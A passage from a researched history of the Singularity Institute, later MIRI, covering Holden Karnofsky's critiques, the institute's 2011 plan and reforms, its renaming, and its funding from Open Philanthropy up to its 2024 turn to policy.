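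The complaint about feedback loops, meaning regular tests against the outside world, went back to the February interview. The institute had very ambitious goals but had passed up chances to test itself on smaller ones. Muehlhauser thought commercial products would distract from the mission, but he wanted tight feedback wherever feasible. He acknowledged that the Future of Humanity Institute, which also made forecasts decades ahead, had more peer-reviewed papers and awards. The comparison is damaging because it suggests that the difficulty of the subject only partly explained the Singularity Institute's thinner record.

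Karnofsky saw no good evidence that the staff were unusually rational, although they and their supporters often implied it. He had read and enjoyed most of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on clear thinking, but he compared them to enjoyable essays about what makes a good basketball player, which don't show that their author can play. As evidence, he wanted to see successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations. He thought overconfidence could do real harm if the staff blamed other people's poor reasoning whenever an argument failed to persuade. Muehlhauser called rationality a weak predictor of success, and Karnofsky replied that it was a strong one among people as privileged as the institute's supporters. Muehlhauser admitted that the staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality, and that the institute's leaders had at many times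 been "pretty irrational about organizational development".

Most of the staff's time also seemed to go to work other than AI or its theory, such as Less Wrong posts, rationality training and popular books. Muehlhauser said this was deliberate, because a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and the institute first had to build a community that could supply both. The explanation is reasonable and fits what the staff had said in February 2011, but it also means that by 2012 donors had mostly paid for preparation for research.

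After complaining about the theft, Karnofsky praised the staff's sincerity and said he had a generally positive impression of the new leaders, though they were too new for him to judge.

### Small chances and the donor-advised fund

Supporters often told Karnofsky that the institute's goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success made it a good investment. He called this a form of Pascal's Mugging, a term that came from the institute. In the thought experiment, a stranger demands your wallet and promises something unimaginably large in return. If you decide by multiplying the size of the promise by any probability above zero, you always hand over the wallet.

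Karnofsky objected to claims whose probability he couldn't estimate at all, not to small probabilities as such. Under his GiveWell post in 2010, he wrote that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the numbers. Nick Beckstead, a reader who later worked for him, answered that a person can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it is above some threshold. He found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could lower existential risk by one in a billion. That is a good answer to the general point, but Karnofsky said he couldn't comfortably put the institute's chance of success above any threshold. The institute's staff never relied on the argument from tiny probabilities. They had told Karnofsky so in February 2011, and Muehlhauser repeated that they thought the chance of a large impact was not tiny.

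Karnofsky considered existential risk a promising cause, but he didn't think donors should fund an organisation just because it was the only one working on their cause. They could put the money in a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that lets a donor set money aside now and recommend recipients later. If they announced that the money was for reducing existential risk, organisations would have a reason to improve or start up. He thought withholding money in this way would do more for the institute's mission than giving it to the institute.

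Muehlhauser first objected that the charity holding the account could overrule the donor, then looked into it and agreed this was unlikely. His better objection was that the institute would be easier to reform than to replace, since it already had donors, staff and experience with an unusual kind of work, and that taking money away would slow its improvement. Under the reply, Wei Dai, a Less Wrong user whom Karnofsky had quoted in his post, asked what sort of organisation would meet Karnofsky's standard and how likely one was to appear within five or ten years if donors waited.

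### A broader mission and a higher bar

In a comment under *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky granted that several of his criticisms lost force if the institute's mission was as broad as the replies suggested. But he thought a broad mission called for a more impressive organisation. Donors have much less to check when an institute promises to reduce AI risk by whatever means seem best than when it promises a theory of safe goals, so they have to rely more on the quality of its people. He had enjoyed the Sequences, the Summit and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which Muehlhauser had listed among the institute's successes, but they weren't enough for him.

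The two sides also disagreed about which charities to compare the institute with. Karnofsky compared it with every charity that asks for donations. Muehlhauser was addressing people who already believed that existential risk mattered most and were choosing among the few groups working on it. Yudkowsky said he would leave comparisons with other kinds of charity to someone else. The narrower comparison is fair for those donors, but it leaves out their option of keeping their money until a better group came along.

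### What had changed by 2016

By September 2016, GiveWell Labs had become the Open Philanthropy Project. That month, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had revised his views. He gave the details in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. The most important change was in his view of the experts. In 2012 he had assumed that computer scientists ignored the institute because they had strong arguments against it. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people in the field, he came to think that most were uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. Then Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which made a similar case to the institute's, received a great deal of positive attention, although he would have predicted neglect or scorn. By early 2015 he had concluded that the risk was real and that no established field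 was expert in it.

He had also lost confidence in the argument about tools. He hadn't seen AI researchers use it against Bostrom's book. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and modern systems were much harder to inspect than he had guessed. He now thought the tool approach was more likely to prove infeasible, though he didn't dismiss it.

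Karnofsky only partly changed his view of feedback loops. He had found more successes from long-range planning and plain reasoning in the history of philanthropy and science than he expected, so he saw some hope for projects with infrequent feedback. He also thought the institute had improved since 2012. But he still considered feedback very powerful and believed that many people concerned about AI risk gave it too little weight. He still thought it unwise to bet on an idea just because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaws, and he still rejected the claim that anyone who cares about future generations would be irrational to give to GiveWell's top charities.

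## The institute's reforms and its change into MIRI

The improvement that Karnofsky acknowledged had begun before he published his critique. In August 2011, four months after Reinhart's first post, the institute released a strategic plan, its first in eleven years of existence. Michael Vassar signed it as president, but the staff, announcing it on Less Wrong in *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), particularly thanked Louie Helm and Luke Muehlhauser, who had both arrived as interns that April. Muehlhauser recalled in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that he had spent over a hundred hours on the plan, working with everyone in the organisation, before the board ratified it.

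### Nine promises

The Singularity Institute's three core strategies were to solve open research problems in Friendly AI theory and related fields, bring in more people and money, and make the organisation work better. For the third, it listed nine goals from the guidelines of Charity Navigator, a charity evaluator that GiveWell had criticised for relying on tax returns. The institute planned to post its Form 990s online, list its board members, publish audited accounts and increase the number of independent board members to five. It also planned to publish policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowers, records retention, officers' pay and privacy.

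The plan also covered what the institute would do with more money, a question that had gone badly in the February interview with GiveWell. If fundraising grew by $500,000 and stayed at that level, the institute would hire two more full-time researchers, run a two-week summer program for students who did well in mathematics and computing contests, and offer large prizes for solving important problems.

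One donor wrote under the announcement that the GiveWell interview had put him off giving again, but that the plan had changed his mind, and he sent $500. Another reader asked why the institute was handing its rationality training to a new organisation but keeping the Summit. Someone from the institute answered that it might eventually hand over the Summit too, but that the training was more urgent.

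### The monthly reports

Muehlhauser became executive director in November 2011 and started publishing monthly progress reports in January. In the first, MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), he admitted that supporters kept telling him they had no idea what the institute was doing. (MIRI has since put its new name into the titles of these old pages.)

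The December report covers a mix of topics under 17 headings. Google had raised its gift of free advertising from $10,000 to $40,000 a month. Helm had finished a donor database. The institute was training a new treasurer, Jesse Liptrap, so that someone outside the organisation would watch its finances, although he was also a long-time donor and a friend. Near the end, in a list of small jobs, the staff mention finishing the 2010 Form 990 and sending it to Reinhart for his examination. He apparently had the return he needed for the update, but he never posted it.

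Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's overview paper, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", is an example of what donors could learn from the monthly reports. In December they had made "continued progress" on it. They were still writing it in January, according to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012). MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, February 2012* (2012) reports that they had released a draft. Donors could see that the paper was progressing, but not whether it was late, because nobody had given a date for it.

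The December report put the launch of the new rationality organisation in late 2012 or early 2013. The organisation was ahead of that schedule by July 2012, when it had a website and tax-exempt status and was running retreats. Few other items could be checked against a date in this way.

The reports included two changes that mattered to donors. In January, Vassar left the presidency for his own medical company, and the Visiting Fellows Program, which Reinhart had expected his money to support, resumed with only one or two fellows at a time. Donors seemed content. MIRI reported raising $143,048.84 in its winter fundraiser, which had a goal of $100,000.

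### Muehlhauser marks the plan

In his May 2012 critique, Karnofsky called the plan and the monthly updates improvements in transparency. But he still saw no clear measures by which the institute was committing to be judged, apart from basic ones like designing a website and vague ones like publishing more papers. In MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the staff agreed that progress updates are hard to interpret unless somebody has defined success beforehand, and they offered the 2011 plan as the definition.

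Muehlhauser had reviewed that plan goal by goal in July. The plan had no deadlines, but he remembered hoping to finish most of it by the end of 2012. He counted six of the nine Charity Navigator goals as met. The institute had posted its Form 990s, listed its board and published every policy except the one on records, which was in progress. It no longer wanted five independent board members, because he had heard too many stories about large boards that couldn't get anything done.

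The audit would have to wait until a bookkeeper had put the accounts in order. When a reader asked about it, Muehlhauser replied that an outside accountant already prepared the tax returns, and that he believed many or most charities of the institute's size went without an audit. Finding a firm to do one for free was "somewhere around #27" on his urgent to-do list.

Meeting six of nine goals in one year is reasonable, but a charity can meet any of those six by putting a document or a list online. An audit and independent board members would have let outsiders check what the institute was doing, but it had postponed the audit and dropped the plan for independent board members.

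Muehlhauser was happiest about the new organisation, now called the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). It taught courses in clearer thinking, like the boot camp that had first interested Reinhart. The institute had wanted it to be separate because working on both AI and rationality training confused people about the institute's purpose. Salamon led the preparations. Muehlhauser thought launching CFAR was perhaps the most impressive thing the institute had done that year, and also the reason it hadn't done much of what it had planned. He judged the institute "a bit behind" where he had hoped it would be.

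Some of the gaps were in the institute's core work. It had done little to estimate the level of AI risk, though Muehlhauser could point to some work, including the two replies to Karnofsky. He wanted money to hire a researcher for this. Yudkowsky's books on rationality were on hold. One donor had not paid a $46,000 pledge despite repeated reminders.

This partly answers Karnofsky. Donors could now compare what the institute had intended with what it did, and Muehlhauser reported failures he could easily have left out. But he had helped write the goals, ran the organisation, and scored the results himself. Because the goals had no dates or amounts, he had wide discretion in scoring them. For example, he scored "clarify the open problems" as done to some degree, and promised that Yudkowsky would begin a series of posts on them in late August. In late September a reader asked whether the series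 was still coming. In October 2013 Yudkowsky said that he needed to describe a bunch of open problems as quickly as possible.

The goals also mostly measured activity. Karnofsky had wanted tests in which other people decide whether the institute has succeeded, such as a product that sells or an endorsement from an impressive expert. Peer review comes closest to such a test because referees can reject a paper, and the institute's publication record had improved. By April, it had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming that year than it had published in all past years combined (MIRI 2012). Muehlhauser himself described the earlier number as very few, so it was easy to exceed.

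Counting papers is a weak test in any case, because a paper with faulty findings still adds to the count. In late 2012 Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute published a study of predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. They found that many forecasters put it 15 to 25 years away, whether they wrote in the 1950s or the 2000s. The announcement of the paper in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) now carries a note that the findings rest on an error in the dataset.

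### More money or a beginner's guide

Muehlhauser had been blunter in May 2012, in a comment under Karnofsky's post. He wrote that before September 2011 the institute had no working donor database, barely tracked what its projects cost, had ignored its accountant's recommendations, and gave its staff very little direct management. He now met regularly with each staff member and read their work logs. He credited Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, with some earlier improvements, including monthly board meetings from February 2010 and monthly financial reports from that December. He thought all these changes brought the institute only to a "basic" level.

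Yudkowsky added that none of it could have happened if donors had waited to see improvements before giving. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, saying that most of the fixes had cost very little and came straight out of a beginner's guide to running nonprofits. When he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had asked for their advice before. He blamed "a gap in general rationality", which is close to what Karnofsky had said.

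Yudkowsky then explained that he hadn't meant that money was the only problem. He had known that he couldn't run the organisation himself, and the people he hoped would run it hadn't succeeded. Donations had kept the institute going until it could take a chance on Muehlhauser. A commenter who had watched the Wikimedia Foundation go through something similar thought it was normal for a young charity to take years over changes that look obvious afterwards. He wrote a blog post recommending the beginner's guide, and learned that Yudkowsky had read it in 2000, while founding the institute.

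That detail counts against both simple explanations. The advice had been available from the start, but it hadn't been enough. The institute also needed to pay someone who would follow it, though one reader was fairly sure that Muehlhauser and Helm together cost less than an earlier summer's fellows program.

Muehlhauser also admitted in the same thread that when he began as an intern in April 2011, he felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, because he could see the institute from the inside. Reinhart worked through the institute's tax returns that same month and came away impressed, but Form 990 does not report problems such as a broken donor database or an ignored accountant.

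### Reinhart's suggestions

Of Reinhart's four suggestions, the institute most fully followed the one to tell donors what its researchers were working on. Its monthly reports named the researchers and described their work. The institute also began tracking the cost of its major projects in detail, but Muehlhauser shared the summary with the board, and Reinhart had wanted donors to see such figures. It put a large part of its savings into a high-interest account and arranged lines of credit. The credit could help cover payroll in a bad month but could not replace the year's reserve Reinhart had in mind. The institute did not follow his suggestion to move somewhere cheaper.

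Reinhart may have had little to do with these changes. GiveWell had questioned the staff two months before he posted, the two interns who did most to change the institute arrived in the same month as his draft, and the transparency goals came from Charity Navigator. The staff clearly knew of his post, since they sent him their next tax return, but neither the plan nor Muehlhauser's review of it mentions him.

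### Selling the Summit

In December 2012 the institute sold the Singularity Summit, its best-known activity, to Singularity University, a teaching organisation that Ray Kurzweil had co-founded (Singularity University, 2012). The sale included the Singularity Institute's name and web address, so the institute had to find new ones. Neither Singularity University's press release nor the institute's newsletter gives the price. The institute put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a future Friendly AI team.

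Reinhart had thought that losing the Summit would hurt the chances of a safe future, but Muehlhauser now thought the Summit had served its purpose. He wrote in the newsletter that after 12 years spent largely on building a movement, the institute had enough supporters to find qualified researchers, if it could afford to hire them. He summed this up as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research".

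The new research associates in that newsletter included Bill Hibbard, an early critic of the institute. He had just won the institute's $1,000 prize for a paper on avoiding unintended behavior in AI.

On 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) explained that researchers it consulted before choosing the name had said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". They had also advised a general name because an organisation's work can change. A new website, launched in February, featured the research prominently and, according to MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013), had a transparency page and a list of top contributors.

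The mathematics had started a little earlier, in November 2012, when Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz spent a week in Berkeley working on one problem related to Friendly AI. The institute mainly wanted to learn how large a research team should be and whether progress on such problems was possible. The four produced a result they estimated was enough for one to three papers. Christiano spent part of 2013 developing it into what MIRI called probabilistic metamathematics, which concerns how a system can assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about itself. He gave a talk on it at Harvard and began a journal article. MIRI advertised further workshops in its *March Newsletter* (2013).

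### The October 2013 conversation

Outsiders still found MIRI's strategy hard to follow. On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, together with Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript. Karnofsky opened by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told one another that MIRI was following a bad strategy, but that he didn't really know what it was doing or why. He had followed the institute for more than three years by then, but evidently hadn't been able to learn this from its newsletters and progress reports.

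Muehlhauser said the institute turned to mathematics because nobody else was making technical progress, and because he expected to learn some things about the danger only by trying to build safe systems. He also said that technical problems attracted more capable people than strategy did and interested academics more. Another reason he gave was that CFAR and other groups had taken over much of the institute's earlier work.

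Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should mainly think about building a Friendly AI itself or about publishing research for others to use. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching an unrelated AI project 30 years later and handing it results that would make it safe. He thought the builders would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start, though that work didn't have to happen at MIRI.

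Steinhardt wasn't convinced that safety had to come first, or that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. In the transcript from MIRI (2014), he and Yudkowsky also disagreed at length about testing. Yudkowsky trusted statistics where conditions stay the same. If you draw from a barrel 1,000 times without a failure, you can be fairly confident about the next draw. But he argued that a superintelligent machine would operate in conditions nobody could test beforehand, and that it could change its own code, so a single error might permanently alter its goals. Steinhardt thought Yudkowsky was asking for formal proof where good testing might do. Muehlhauser said a careful team would use both, as engineers do when they send a robot to Mars.

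This disagreement matters to donors because it affects what evidence MIRI could offer them. Karnofsky had asked for experiments and feedback. If Yudkowsky was right, donors would learn little about the case MIRI cared about from successful experiments on present-day systems, and they would have to judge the mathematics instead.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

In 2016, Open Philanthropy set up a fairly extensive review of five research results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best. All five came from Agent Foundations, MIRI's program of mathematical research on how a highly capable AI could reason and choose reliably. Open Philanthropy still found the work "especially difficult to evaluate".

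It still recommended a grant of $500,000, about the institute's annual spending in 2011. It did so because of other considerations, despite "strong reservations" about the research. The grant is therefore poor evidence that the research was good, though a donor who saw only the sum might think it was.

The grant was MIRI's largest so far (MIRI 2016). Together with $300,000 from the donor Blake Borgeson, it was meant to help double the research team again under Nate Soares. Soares wrote in *I am Nate Soares, AMA* in June 2015 that he had just taken over as executive director. Smaller donors were still important. In a fundraiser that autumn, 251 people gave $589,248, $160,000 short of the target.

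In Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), the foundation recommended $3,750,000 over three years, two and a half times as much per year as the previous grant. It recalled that in 2016 it had been unconvinced of the value of MIRI's approach compared with other AI safety research, and had trouble assessing its technical quality. A further $2,652,500 over two years followed in February 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) lists a panel, the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, as that grant's investigator.

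By July 2022 MIRI had received more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an entry on EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively. The three grants above make up less than half of that. The entry also lists just under $900,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a little more than $670,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. In 2011 Reinhart had worried about the institute's reliance on a few large donors. By 2022 MIRI was much richer, and among its institutional funders it relied mostly on Open Philanthropy, which had given about 90% of the three funders' total.

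### Into policy

MIRI later changed direction again and moved into policy. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) listed promoting cooperation to halt AI progress among MIRI's priorities. One reader asked how MIRI should divide its effort between that and speeding up the enhancement of human intelligence. Another asked how confident MIRI was that an organisation built for foundational research could make a difference in policy. In 2025 MIRI was raising money from the public again and advertised the fundraiser in a banner at the top of its website.
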